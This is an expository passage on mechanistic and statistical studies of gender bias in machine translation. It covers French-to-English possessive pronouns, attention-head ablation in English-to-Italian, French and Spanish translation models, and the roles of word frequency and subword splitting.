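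The second measure, r(u), is for professions whose French subject does show gender. It compares the probability of *his* after the feminine form with its probability after the masculine form:

r(u) = 1 − P(his | feminine subject) / P(his | masculine subject)

The value of r is 0 if the subject's gender makes no difference and close to 1 if *his* is far less likely after a feminine subject. With the average probabilities for subjects whose article and noun both show gender, r is 1 − 0.278/0.589 = 0.53. Over the test set, the mean was 0.46 and the median 0.56. In 0.7% of cases r was negative, meaning that *his* was more likely after the feminine subject than after the masculine one.

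The mean and median differ because r can't rise above 1 but can fall far below 0. If *his* had a probability of 0.2 for a male worker and 0.5 for a female one, r would be −1.5. A few such cases can pull down the mean, so the median is more reliable.

A more serious limitation is that r doesn't include the probability of *her*. In the example above, changing the subject from masculine to feminine divides the probability of *his* by 2.1 and multiplies that of *her* by 5.8. Together these make up the twelvefold shift described earlier, and r measures only the smaller part. An intervention could greatly reduce the probability of *her* after a feminine subject without changing r.

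### Three interventions from 2022

Wisniewski and colleagues altered the French side of the system in three ways, which they call u1, u2 and u3.

In u1, they replaced *son* with the system's vector for unknown words before encoding. This removes the word itself, but the encoder can still add the subject's gender to the replacement vector.

In u2, they replaced the encoder's output representation of *son*. For each profession, they averaged the representations from the masculine and feminine sentences and used the average in both. The system still has the word *son* but can't get the subject's gender from it, so any remaining difference between the two sentences must have another source. This is a cleaner test than the 2021 neutral replacement, which averaged over all professions and so also removed information specific to each one.

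In u3, they did the same with the profession noun, averaging the outputs for *rédacteur* and *rédactrice*, for example, subword by subword. This works only if both forms split into the same number of subwords.

| Intervention | Mean r, before and after | Median r, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| u1: *son* becomes an unknown word | 0.49, 0.18 | 0.56, 0.34 |
| u2: *son* loses the subject's gender | 0.46, 0.48 | 0.558, 0.559 |
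| u3: the noun loses its gender | 0.46, 0.50 | 0.558, 0.549 |

The u1 means start from a higher value because the researchers left out seven extreme cases.

Before u1, *his* was typically 44% as likely after a feminine subject as after a masculine one. After u1, it was 66% as likely, so the subject's gender made less difference. The average b also moved further from 0, so *his* had an even larger lead in sentences without gender marking. u2 and u3 had almost no effect on the median. Wisniewski and colleagues add that the averages hide large effects on a few sentences where r was unusually low.

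### The researchers' reading

Wisniewski and colleagues take these results as support for the idea that correlations between English words explain most of the imbalance between *his* and *her*. In their view, the decoder picks up these correlations through self-attention, and the gender of the French subject has little effect.

As remedies, they propose balancing the pronouns in the training text and strengthening the transfer of gender from French, for example by building syntactic dependencies into the attention mechanism.

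There is good evidence that English favors *his*, including the probabilities from the language model described earlier. Zhu and colleagues found that this model didn't reliably choose *her* even after English nouns that show gender, such as *actress*. They concluded that the English context is enough to produce *his*, while *her* requires information from the French. The u1 result also suggests that English favors *his*, because the lead of *his* grew when the system lost *son* and so probably doesn't come from that word.

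But it doesn't follow that the French gender counts for little. In forced decoding, the English before the possessive is "The writer has finished" for both the man and the woman, so a system that relied only on English would give *his* the same probability in both cases, and r would be 0. The median r was 0.56 before the interventions and stayed at about that level after u2 and u3. The French gender therefore still had an effect after both replacements, through a route that neither had blocked.

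The article's conclusion is closer to this view than to the researchers' reading of the interventions. The researchers write there that the transfer of gender is complex and that the source sentence seems to play a leading role. The two statements are compatible if, as the comparison with the language model suggested, English favors *his* and the French gender reduces that advantage but often doesn't overcome it.

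### Why each route can look unimportant

Suppose a decoder can get the subject's gender from two places, the French subject and *son*. The table gives r for four imaginary decoders when a researcher removes the gender from one or both places. The last row shows the real system.

| Decoder | Nothing removed | Gender removed from *son* | Gender removed from the subject | Gender removed from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
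| Uses English only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the French subject only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds the two signals | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Uses whichever signal is stronger | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| French–English system | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 (noun only) | not measured |

A decoder that uses the stronger of two signals is unaffected when only one is removed, because it can still use the other. A researcher who tested the two places that carry these signals one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although together they account for the whole effect.

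This can happen in real models. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. Removing one attention head's contribution from a normal run reduced the gap by 0.29. Restoring the same head's contribution in a run on altered text, which lacked the information the model needed, increased the gap by 2.58. Of the model's 144 heads, it ranked first in importance by restoration but twelfth by removal. The interventions of 2021 and 2022 were all removals, except for the feminine and masculine replacements of *son*.

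There is also evidence against assuming that the routes are redundant. Vig and colleagues found that the separate indirect effects of GPT-2's attention heads on gender bias added up to nearly the same total as their joint effect (differences of 0.7% to 11.3%). If the heads had been compensating for one another, the totals would probably not have been so close. They also found that removing and restoring a head's contribution had nearly the same effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute this to the small change in the text, from *she* to *he*, and prove that the possible difference between the two tests shrinks as the model's internal values for the two inputs become more alike. The French test sentences also differ only in their subjects. But on a gender-bias task based on the work of Vig and colleagues, removal and restoration ranked the heads quite differently (a correlation of 0.60,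 compared with 0.996 on a task about singular and plural verbs). Nobody has made this comparison for the French–English system.

### Gaps in the interventions

The u3 intervention probably didn't remove gender from the subject. Wisniewski and colleagues say it was meant to make the representations of the whole subject group independent of the noun's gender, but the procedure they describe averages only the noun's representations and leaves those of *la* and *le* unchanged.

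The finished translations showed that the article is the stronger of the two cues. In *la journaliste* and *le journaliste*, only the article differs, so replacing the noun's representation removes only the gender that the encoder has copied onto the noun. After u3, the direct route was therefore still available, and the decoder could behave as in the second row of the table above, using the subject alone.

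The researchers took the fall in the median after u3, from 0.558 to 0.549, as evidence that some gender information passes through the English noun. But the fall is tiny, and the mean rose. Removing gender from the French noun would weaken both the direct route and the one through *writer*, so the result can't distinguish between them.

The unknown-word vector used as the replacement in u1 must have appeared seldom in training, and hardly ever between *terminé* and *travail*, because the system splits rare words into familiar pieces. Some of the drop in r may therefore be a reaction to unfamiliar input. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which replaces internal values to study gender bias in models that process images, similarly notes that such experiments measure how the output responds to a replacement, which may differ from what happens in normal operation.

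Even if the replacement were natural, u1 would change the meaning of the sentence, because without *son* the French no longer indicates that the work belongs to anyone. "The writer has finished the work" becomes a reasonable translation, and Wisniewski and colleagues suspect that *the* became more likely than either pronoun. Any remaining probability of *his* may then come mostly from the English, which is the same for both genders. In that case, r would fall even if the system used the subject's gender whenever it had to translate a possessive. Replacing *son* with the article *le* would remove the possessive without introducing an unfamiliar vector, and comparing the two results would show how much of the drop comes from the unfamiliar input.

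The proposal to build syntax into attention also has a problem. In a standard analysis of the French sentence, *son* depends on *travail*, which is the object of *terminé*, and *rédactrice* is the subject of *terminé*. *Son* and *rédactrice* are linked by coreference, not by a dependency, so attention that followed syntactic dependencies would have to pass the gender through *terminé* and *travail*. It could help more with connecting *la* to *rédactrice*, but the encoder already seems to do this well. Coreference links, or a training penalty like the one the team tried later in 2022, would address the possessive more directly.

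### An experiment that could decide

To find out which routes the system uses, researchers could remove the gender from every French word and then restore it in one place at a time. They would take pairs such as *le rédacteur* and *la rédactrice*, whose nouns split into the same number of subwords, and average the two sentences' encoder outputs at each position, from the article to the end marker. The decoder would then get the same input for the man and the woman, so r would be 0. Any later rise in r would come from the gender they restored.

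Forced decoding would also let them choose when to put it back, and so separate the direct route from the one through the English noun.

| Where they restore the gender | When the decoder has access to it | Route tested |
|---|---|---|
| French article and noun | only when it chooses the possessive | direct |
| French article and noun | only while it processes "The writer has" | through the English noun |
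| *son* | only when it chooses the possessive | through *son* |

If each restoration alone brought r back to about 0.56, the routes would be redundant, and the system could still be using *son* despite the lack of any effect in u2. If only the direct restoration did so, the researchers would have been right about *son* in 2021. Restoring the gender in *travail* or in the full stop would also show whether the decoder uses what the probes found there.

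The claim about English needs a different test, because r doesn't measure how much more probable *his* is than *her* in general. Researchers could average the gender out of the French, compare the two probabilities, and then block the possessive's access to *writer*, much as Li and colleagues blocked access to *que* in their French language model. If this gap shrank, the system would be associating the profession with men. Otherwise, the gap would come from the other English words or from what remains of the French. The scale log₂ [p(her) / p(his)] would suit both experiments better than r, since it includes both pronouns.

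Wisniewski and colleagues planned further interventions to separate the decoder from the encoder. They also suggest averaging the noun's representation from the first layer of the encoder onward, so that its gender can't spread to other words. This would in effect make every profession epicene, as they say, but the representation of the noun's article would have to be averaged too.

Researchers have since applied activation patching to much larger translation models. *Translation Heads* (2026) uses it on language models from three families to separate how they choose the output language from how they transfer meaning. It covers 20 translation directions with one of the models. The paper doesn't examine gender. Manna and colleagues did so in experiments from November 2026, but they switched off attention heads instead of replacing the representations of particular words.

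## Attention to the pronoun and the removal of attention heads

In a Transformer, one word's representation can take in information from another only through attention. If the gender of *she* affects how a model translates *librarian*, some attention heads must have passed that information on, directly or through other words. Manna and colleagues looked for these heads in 2025 and March 2026 by measuring attention weights. In November 2026 they switched heads off to see whether the translation changed.

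### What an attention weight is

For each subword, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update subword i, the head multiplies its query qᵢ by the key kⱼ of every subword j it has access to, number by number, and adds up the results. It divides this score by the square root of m, the length of the key:

eᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √m

It then turns the scores into weights:

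αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₙ exp(eᵢₙ)

For example, if three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for subword i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Researchers say that a head "attends" to a word when it gives that word a large weight.

A weight of 0.67 on *she* means that the value of *she* makes up a large part of the mix. But that value may contain little information about gender, and later layers may not use the result. *Contribution Weights* (2026) compares raw weights with a measure that also includes the size and direction of what each word adds. For every model and data set tested, this measure better predicted which words a language model could lose without harm.

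### Does attention explain a decision?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights usually don't explain a model's predictions. They found that the weights often didn't correlate with other measures of a word's importance, such as how strongly the output responds to small changes in that word. They also found very different weights that led to the same prediction. If a model gives the same answer when it attends to other words, its original weights don't explain that answer well.

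In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the first finding but disputed the conclusion drawn from the second. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without changing the part of the network that computes them, so no trained model would have produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a decision can have several explanations, and that attention may provide one of them.

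They then tested whether the models needed attention. In classifying news articles by topic, a model forced to weight every word equally had an F1 score of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for the normal model. Changing the weights could hardly make a difference in this task, so the task couldn't show whether the weights explain anything. In diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

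In another test, they passed the trained model's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbors. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with those weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The trained weights therefore contained information about which words mattered, even for a different network.

Most of this evidence comes from models that sort texts into categories. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews later work and reports that whether attention explains a model's output depends on the task. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that changing the learned attention weights clearly damaged translation, while in single-text classification attention did little more than switch inputs on and off.

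The review also describes an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who penalized classifiers for attending to gendered pronouns in training data where those pronouns strongly predicted the answer. The classifiers still relied on the pronouns, but their attention weights no longer showed it. A low attention weight on *she* therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores the word.

Attention weights help researchers choose which heads to investigate, but testing what those heads do requires an intervention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the practice of removing heads to these doubts about the weights.

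### Heads that link pronouns with nouns

Researchers had already changed individual heads in translation models to study how the models translate English *it*. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) tested English-to-German translation on ContraPro, the pronoun test described earlier, with versions of OPUS-MT and NLLB-200 that can use preceding sentences as context.

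For each head, the researchers measured the weight between the pronoun and the words relevant to it. They then set that weight to 0.01 or 0.99, left the head's other scores unchanged, and checked how often the model still preferred the correct pronoun.

In OPUS-MT, a head's attention to a relevant word was only loosely related to its effect on accuracy. Six cross-attention heads stood out for attending to the English pronoun when the model chose the German one, but changing their attention weights affected accuracy for only two of them. An encoder head gave little weight to the noun that the pronoun referred to, yet forcing it to attend to that noun raised accuracy by up to two percentage points.

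The most influential head was in the decoder and connected the German pronoun with the German noun. Accuracy was about 80% before any intervention. Setting this head's weight to 0.01 lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, and setting it to 0.99 raised it by more than 5. When the researchers trained selected heads to attend more strongly to the right words, accuracy rose by up to 5 points and translation quality didn't fall.

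So single heads can help a translation model connect a pronoun with its antecedent. But the models in these tests had the correct German noun in the preceding text, and its gender was grammatical. To translate *librarian* into Italian, a model has to use a pronoun that comes later in the English sentence and indicates a person's gender. The decoder head that mattered most for *it* would not help, because no earlier Italian word shows the librarian's gender.

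### Attention to *she* and *he*

In 2025, Manna and colleagues measured how much the English profession noun attended to the pronoun in the encoders of OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART. They used only minimal pairs that the model had translated correctly. They also checked cross-attention from the Italian profession to the English pronoun but found no notable patterns.

The sentences had about 13 words on average, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give each word a weight of about 1/13, or 0.08. Manna and colleagues looked for heads that gave the pronoun a weight well above this. OPUS-MT had one, in the second of its six encoder layers. NLLB-200 and mBART each had at least two, in deeper layers.

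Feminine pronouns generally received strong attention from a few heads, while attention to masculine pronouns was weaker and more spread out, especially in OPUS-MT and mBART. In NLLB-200, some heads responded more to feminine pronouns and others more to masculine ones. NLLB-200 and mBART got more pairs right than OPUS-MT, so Manna and colleagues suggest that spreading the processing over several heads may help. This is a guess, because there are only three models and they also differ in size and training.

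The difference between *she* and *he* is also hard to separate from stereotypes. Most of the pairs that OPUS-MT solved involved a female-stereotyped profession, so the sentence with *she* fit the stereotype and the sentence with *he* went against it. Only about 17 of the roughly 97 solved pairs involved a male-stereotyped profession, which is too few to tell the effect of the pronoun from the effect of the stereotype. Manna and colleagues say that this imbalance prevents firm conclusions.

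In March 2026, Manna and colleagues measured attention in Llama2, TowerBase and TowerInstruct. These models have no encoder, so the researchers measured attention to the English pronoun while the model was generating the Italian article and noun. They averaged the weights over 195 correctly translated pairs per model and focused on feminine pronouns, which again attracted more attention than masculine ones.

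Attention to *she* was strongest in layers 8 to 20 of 32 and close to zero elsewhere. Two heads in layer 15 stood out. The table gives their average weights on the feminine pronoun when the model wrote the profession that the pronoun refers to and when it wrote the word for the other person in the sentence.

| Head and person | Llama2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 10, right person | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
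| Head 10, other person | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Head 25, right person | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Head 25, other person | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Most of the increase in attention to the pronoun came between Llama2 and TowerBase, but TowerBase was no better than Llama2 at getting both halves of a pair right. That improved only with instruction tuning, when attention hardly changed. Manna and colleagues suggest that TowerBase had learned to pick up the pronoun, and that instruction tuning taught the model to use it. The same figures would also fit attention heads that have little effect on the translation.

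The low weights for the other person are better evidence that the model uses grammar than anything in the 2025 measurements. A model that gave everyone the pronoun's gender would be expected to attend to *she* for both people. But the person the pronoun refers to comes second in about two thirds of WinoMT sentences, so a head that attended to the pronoun only while the model wrote the second profession would produce a similar difference without identifying whom *she* refers to. Separate averages for sentences where that person comes first would test this explanation.

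### Removing the heads

In November 2026, Manna and colleagues tested whether such heads affect the translation. They used TowerInstruct, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus and proceeded as follows:

1. Each model translated the minimal pairs, and the researchers kept those it got right.
2. They ranked all of the model's heads by their average attention to the pronoun while the model wrote the profession and its article. They made separate rankings for *she* and *he*.
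3. They set the output of the top-ranked head to zero, then those of the top two, and so on up to the top 20.
4. Each time, they recorded the probabilities of the most likely masculine and feminine articles at the point where the model chooses one, such as *il* or *la* in Italian.
5. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen heads.

They left out German, for the reason given earlier, and French phrases such as *l'artiste*. In French and Spanish, they kept only articles that the model writes as a single subword, so that the two probabilities come from the same prediction step. Finally, they dropped cases in which the complete model didn't give the right article a higher probability than the wrong one.

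When the English sentence contained *she*, removing a few heads shifted the probability toward the masculine article. In TowerInstruct, the masculine became more likely on average after four heads were removed in Italian, five in French and six in Spanish. GemmaX2 showed a shift when the first head was removed and a larger one at the seventh head in Italian and French and the twelfth in Spanish. In TowerPlus, the shift was gradual. When the sentence contained *he*, the probabilities hardly changed. Removing up to 20 random heads also made little difference.

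The flip rate is the share of cases in which the model preferred the right article before heads were removed and the wrong one afterward. The researchers calculated it at the point where each curve began to level off, so the number of removed heads differs from row to row. The last column of the table is calculated from the two flip rates.

| Model and language | Pairs | Heads removed | Flips with *she* | Flips with *he* | Pairs still right for both, at least |
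|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct, Italian | 358 | 4 of 1,024 | 74.3% | 9.5% | 16.2% |
| TowerInstruct, French | 398 | 5 | 79.1% | 4.3% | 16.6% |
| TowerInstruct, Spanish | 336 | 6 | 74.7% | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| GemmaX2, Italian | 403 | 12 of 672 | 49.6% | 8.2% | 42.2% |
| GemmaX2, French | 603 | 17 | 51.9% | 8.1% | 40.0% |
| GemmaX2, Spanish | 521 | 17 | 51.1% | 5.0% | 43.9% |
| TowerPlus, Italian | 673 | 7 of 672 | 27.2% | 0.6% | 72.2% |
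| TowerPlus, French | 765 | 16 | 27.8% | 1.4% | 70.8% |
| TowerPlus, Spanish | 656 | 15 | 19.2% | 0.6% | 80.2% |

Removing four of TowerInstruct's 1,024 attention heads turned three quarters of its correct feminine articles in Italian into masculine ones. This is good evidence that those heads help the pronoun affect the article.

The last column shows how much of the pronoun's effect remains. If neither article in a pair flips, the model still writes *la* with *she* and *il* with *he*, so it must still be using the pronoun. In TowerPlus, neither article flipped in at least 70% of the pairs. TowerPlus, which followed pronouns best of the three models, therefore depended least on the heads that attend most to pronouns.

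TowerPlus may distribute the task over more heads, as Manna and colleagues suggest, or it may use indirect routes. One head can copy the gender of *she* into the representation of a later token, such as the full stop, and another head can read it from there. Ranking heads by their attention to the pronoun misses the second head. As with the French *son*, removing one route has little effect if another route can replace it.

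### A masculine default corrected by context

Manna and colleagues conclude that the models start from a masculine default and use context to correct it. On this account, a model writes *il bibliotecario* unless the sentence gives it evidence for *la bibliotecaria*. Removing the heads that supply this evidence changes only the feminine translations. They cite a similar result from speech translation, where Conti and colleagues (2025) removed the acoustic information about the speaker's gender and saw far more changes from feminine to masculine than the reverse.

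In TowerPlus, which combines a strong default with a high MPA, tuning appears to have strengthened the correction and left the default in place.

The default is not the whole story, however. Flip rates also depended on the profession, as the Italian results show.

| Model | *she*, female-stereotyped job | *she*, male-stereotyped job | *he*, male-stereotyped job | *he*, female-stereotyped job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
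| TowerInstruct | 69.3% | 78.5% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| GemmaX2 | 31.3% | 69.8% | 0.0% | 15.6% |
| TowerPlus | 28.8% | 26.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

After the attention heads were removed, GemmaX2 gave masculine translations to more than twice as many women in male-stereotyped jobs as in female-stereotyped ones. It also gave feminine translations to 15.6% of the men in female-stereotyped jobs, which a masculine default can't explain. With less information from the pronoun, GemmaX2 relied partly on that default and partly on associations between professions and genders. In TowerPlus, the profession made little difference.

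The results therefore suggest that statistical association and context both affect which gender the model chooses. The model starts from the association, and the pronoun moves it away. Removing the heads weakens the pronoun's effect, so the model follows the association more often.

The flip rates don't show that the models process *she* and *he* differently. Suppose a model's log-odds of the feminine article, log₂ [p(*la*) / p(*il*)], start at −5, and that *she* adds 7 while *he* subtracts 7. The pronouns have equal and opposite effects. If removing some heads wipes out both effects, and the two articles are the only options, the result is:

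| Pronoun | Log-odds before | Probability of right article before | Log-odds after | Probability of right article after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *she* | 2 | 80% | −5 | 3% |
| *he* | −12 | 99.98% | −5 | 97% |

The probability of the feminine article falls sharply and that of the masculine article barely changes, although the model has lost exactly as much information from *he* as from *she*. A strong masculine default would produce the published pattern whether or not the models use *he*. To find out whether they do, the researchers would need to compare the change in log-odds for the two pronouns instead of the change in probability.

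Attention provides some separate evidence of a difference between *she* and *he*. Averaged over all heads, the weight on the pronoun was higher with *she* than with *he* for every model and language. In Italian translations, the averages were 0.006 for *she* and 0.004 for *he* in TowerInstruct, and 0.015 and 0.012 in TowerPlus. Translation tuning raised attention to *she* but not to *he* in TowerInstruct, and to both in TowerPlus. Manna and colleagues accept that *he* may work through other or more widely spread components that their ranking doesn't pick out.

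### What the removal leaves open

Removing 20 random heads is a weak control because many heads in a large model contribute little to any given word, so losing them may do no harm. The heads that attend to the pronoun may also carry other information from the English sentence. Without much of that information, the model would probably fall back on the masculine, so the stable masculine articles could result from general damage. A stricter control would remove heads from the same layers that attend equally strongly to some other English word, and check whether the model still chooses the right profession noun.

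The test also covers only pairs the models already translated correctly. After all exclusions, 336 to 765 of the 1,582 pairs (21% to 48%) remained. TowerInstruct got about two thirds of the Italian pairs wrong, and the experiment can't show why. The heads may attend too little to the pronoun in those sentences, or they may attend to it but fail to outweigh the default.

Researchers could use the method of Mąka and colleagues to distinguish these explanations by forcing the same heads to attend strongly to *she* in the failed pairs. If the article became feminine, the heads had been giving the pronoun too little weight. If it stayed masculine, more attention would not be enough, and training those heads to attend more, a remedy Manna and colleagues proposed in 2025, would probably not help much.

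The main gap is that the experiment scores only the article of the person the pronoun refers to, so it does not test whether the model follows the grammar. A model that resolves the pronoun and one that translates everyone in the sentence as a woman both need a head that carries the gender of *she* to the right noun. Removing that head would have the same effect on the article in both models.

A further test could compare two invented sentences, "The farmer who had hurt herself thanked the baker" and "The farmer thanked the baker who had hurt herself". "Herself" refers to the farmer in the first and the baker in the second, so a model that follows the grammar should write *la contadina* only in the first and *la panettiera* only in the second. Researchers could then remove heads and check the gender of both articles. If both became masculine, those heads carry the information that someone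 is a woman. If the feminine moved to the wrong person or spread to both, the heads help determine which person the pronoun refers to.

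## Word frequency and word splitting as rival explanations

A model can have attention heads that carry the gender of *she* to the right noun and still write *il meccanico*, because its training text hardly ever uses a feminine word for a mechanic. The error would then not come from weak grammar, or necessarily from a stereotype. Feminine job titles are generally rarer than masculine ones, and tokenizers split rare words into more subwords, so either rarity or splitting could cause the error.

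The problem word splitting causes depends on the direction of translation. A French-to-English system has to identify the gender of a French noun that may be split into several pieces, while an English-to-Italian system has to produce the feminine noun, and every extra piece is another prediction that can go wrong.

### Accuracy by number of subwords

Of the 2,393 different French job titles in Wisniewski and colleagues' test set, 28.7% never occur in the system's training text, and 58.3% occur ten times or fewer. The system chose the right English possessive in 68.7% of sentences when the French noun stayed whole, but in only 45.2% when the noun was split into four or more pieces.

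Much of this fall occurs because nouns that stay whole are mostly masculine, and the system does better on masculine sentences regardless of how the noun is split. The last column of the table gives the accuracy we would expect from the mix of masculine, feminine and unmarked sentences alone.

| Subwords in the French noun | Sentences | Masculine share | Accuracy | Expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
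| 1 | 574 | 67% | 68.7% | 63% |
| 2 | 1,185 | 45% | 52.5% | 51% |
| 3 | 1,093 | 42% | 47.5% | 51% |
| 4 or more | 542 | 37% | 45.2% | 48% |

The mix accounts for about 14 points of the 24-point difference between the first and last rows. Word splitting, or the rarity that causes it, could account for the other 10.

Forced decoding gives different results for the two genders. The next table gives the average probabilities that Wisniewski and colleagues published in 2022 for sentences where the French shows gender. The last column, calculated from these averages, is the factor by which a feminine subject raises the odds of *her* against *his*.

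| Subwords | Feminine subject: *his* | Feminine subject: *her* | Masculine subject: *his* | Masculine subject: *her* | Effect on the odds of *her* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.315 | 0.569 | 0.040 | × 19 |
| 2 | 0.251 | 0.238 | 0.547 | 0.035 | × 15 |
| 3 | 0.295 | 0.185 | 0.546 | 0.038 | × 9 |
| 4 or more | 0.289 | 0.176 | 0.544 | 0.039 | × 8 |

The system clearly prefers *her* to *his* only when a feminine noun is not split into pieces. It still responds to gender in nouns split into the most pieces, but less than half as strongly. For masculine subjects, the number of pieces makes almost no difference, because the system defaults to *his* when it doesn't detect a noun's gender, and *his* is correct for them. Rarity can therefore help explain when the system uses the masculine default, but not why the default is masculine.

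### Feminine endings

Splitting doesn't have to hide gender. Some of the final pieces occur only in feminine nouns, so they should be reliable cues.

| Final piece | Feminine nouns in the test set | *his* | *her* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *-use* | 208 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| *-euse* | 199 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| *-ière* | 129 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| *-atrice* | 76 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| *-ienne* | 54 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| *-trice* | 46 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
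| *-rice* | 30 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

*Her* is more likely than *his* after only two of the seven. Wisniewski and colleagues attribute this to statistical word splitting, which cuts the same ending in different places. For example, *-use* is a badly cut *-euse*, and *-atrice*, *-trice* and *-rice* overlap, so the system has to learn the gender of each piece separately. The researchers expect that splitting words at their grammatical boundaries would help with rare nouns but might hurt frequent ones, which now stay whole.

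Meaning may also matter, because French uses *-euse* for machines as well as women, as in *agrafeuse* ("stapler"). That would explain why *his* and *her* together reach only 0.48 after *-euse*, compared with 0.62 after *-atrice*.

Epicene nouns, which have the same form for men and women, are a better test of whether rare feminine forms cause the gap in accuracy between men and women. *Journaliste*, for example, has the same frequency and is split into the same pieces in *le journaliste* and *la journaliste*. Yet in sentences with such nouns, the system was right for 84.4% of men and 31.6% of women, a gap of 53 points. When the noun had separate masculine and feminine forms, the gap was 44 points (76.8% and 33.3%). The gap therefore doesn't depend on the feminine noun being rarer or longer than the masculine one.

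### Can surface features predict the errors?

In 2021, Wisniewski and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether the system would choose the right possessive for a given French sentence. They trained and tested it on 100 random splits of the sentences, as they did with the probes.

| Features the regression used | Accuracy of its predictions |
|---|---|
| Gender of the noun | 73.9% |
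| Gender of the article | 74.5% |
| Whether article and noun both show gender | 74.5% |
| Number of subwords in the noun | 74.5% |
| Frequency of the noun in the training text | 74.5% |
| All three gender features | 81.5% |
| All features | 82.2% |

The researchers took the high scores of single features as a sign that the system chooses the possessive mostly from surface information, without a linguistic analysis of the sentence.

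But it is odd that four such different features have exactly the same score, and the number of subwords can't reach 74.5% on the full test set. Someone who knew only that number would do best to predict "right" for nouns with one or two pieces and "wrong" for the others. The correct predictions would be:

0.687 × 574 + 0.525 × 1,185 + 0.525 × 1,093 + 0.548 × 542 ≈ 1,887

That is 55.6% of the 3,394 sentences.

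The regression may have used only the roughly 2,392 translations that contain *his* or *her*. The pronoun is right in 74.4% of these, so a regression that always predicted "right" would score about 74.5%, and the four features may have added nothing. The other scores also fit this subset. Feminine nouns led to the right pronoun almost exactly half of the time, so knowing the noun's gender would hardly help. Knowing the gender of both article and noun would allow a score of up to 82.0%, close to the published 81.5%. Wisniewski and colleagues don't mention leaving out any sentences, so this is only a reconstruction.

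If the regression is right, it provides little evidence that splitting and frequency matter. Adding splitting and frequency to the gender features raised the score by only 0.7 points. The gender features do predict errors, but mainly because the system is wrong about women more often than about men, which restates the masculine default. A system that analyzed every sentence correctly and then gave too much weight to *his* would make equally predictable errors.

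### Frequency and splitting in the target language

Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, studied the opposite direction, from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew. They tested OPUS-MT and mBART50 on WinoMT sentences. Native speakers supplied masculine and feminine translations for 40 professions, giving 67 pairs in German, 54 in Hebrew and 45 in Spanish. The researchers counted how often each form occurred in a public sample of about a million sentences per language from the collection that OPUS-MT was trained on.

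Feminine forms split into more pieces than masculine ones, and anti-stereotypical forms into more than stereotypical ones. For OPUS-MT, the researchers correlated the difference in length within each pair with the difference in F1 score, and the model tended to do better on the shorter form. The correlation was between −0.37 and −0.41 for stereotypical versus anti-stereotypical forms, and statistically significant in all three languages. For masculine versus feminine forms, it was between −0.11 and −0.25 and not significant in any of them.

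They then tested whether length still mattered after accounting for frequency, and found no evidence that it did (p = 0.78 in German, 0.62 in Spanish and 0.39 in Hebrew). They concluded that frequency affects both the number of pieces and the accuracy, and that splitting adds no significant effect of its own. With so few pairs, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The researchers also tested two changes to OPUS-MT. In the first, they trained only its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent subwords, on sentences such as "She is the [profession]", with equal numbers of *he* and *she*. In the second, they also added every profession form to the vocabulary so that none would be split into subwords.

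| Language and version | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, original | 62.2 | 9.6 | 12.5 | 31.4 |
| German, balanced training | 67.1 | −2.9 | 21.5 | 31.3 |
| German, balanced training and whole words | 67.8 | 1.1 | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Spanish, original | 56.3 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 42.8 |
| Spanish, balanced training | 58.9 | 10.9 | 20.0 | 42.0 |
| Spanish, balanced training and whole words | 58.0 | 14.0 | 18.2 | 38.3 |
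| Hebrew, original | 52.1 | 12.3 | 40.4 | 36.0 |
| Hebrew, balanced training | 54.0 | 7.8 | 35.1 | 35.8 |
| Hebrew, balanced training and whole words | 52.4 | 10.4 | 40.7 | 35.1 |

Balanced training raised accuracy by two to five points and narrowed the gap between men and women. Keeping the words whole added almost nothing and lowered translation quality. This test may understate the effect of splitting, though, because the whole words were new vocabulary entries that the model learned from only one simple sentence pattern. Balanced training also widened the stereotype gap in German and Spanish, so it weakened the masculine default without removing the links between professions and genders.

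Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, found that splitting has an effect of its own. Common methods build a vocabulary by adding one subword at a time, in order of a score such as frequency, and stop at an arbitrary size. Subwords just above and just below the cutoff are therefore nearly alike, except that those below it are split. Keeping a word whole made it up to 17 times as probable in English language models with fewer than 100 million parameters, and about 2.7 times as probable in models with 850 million.

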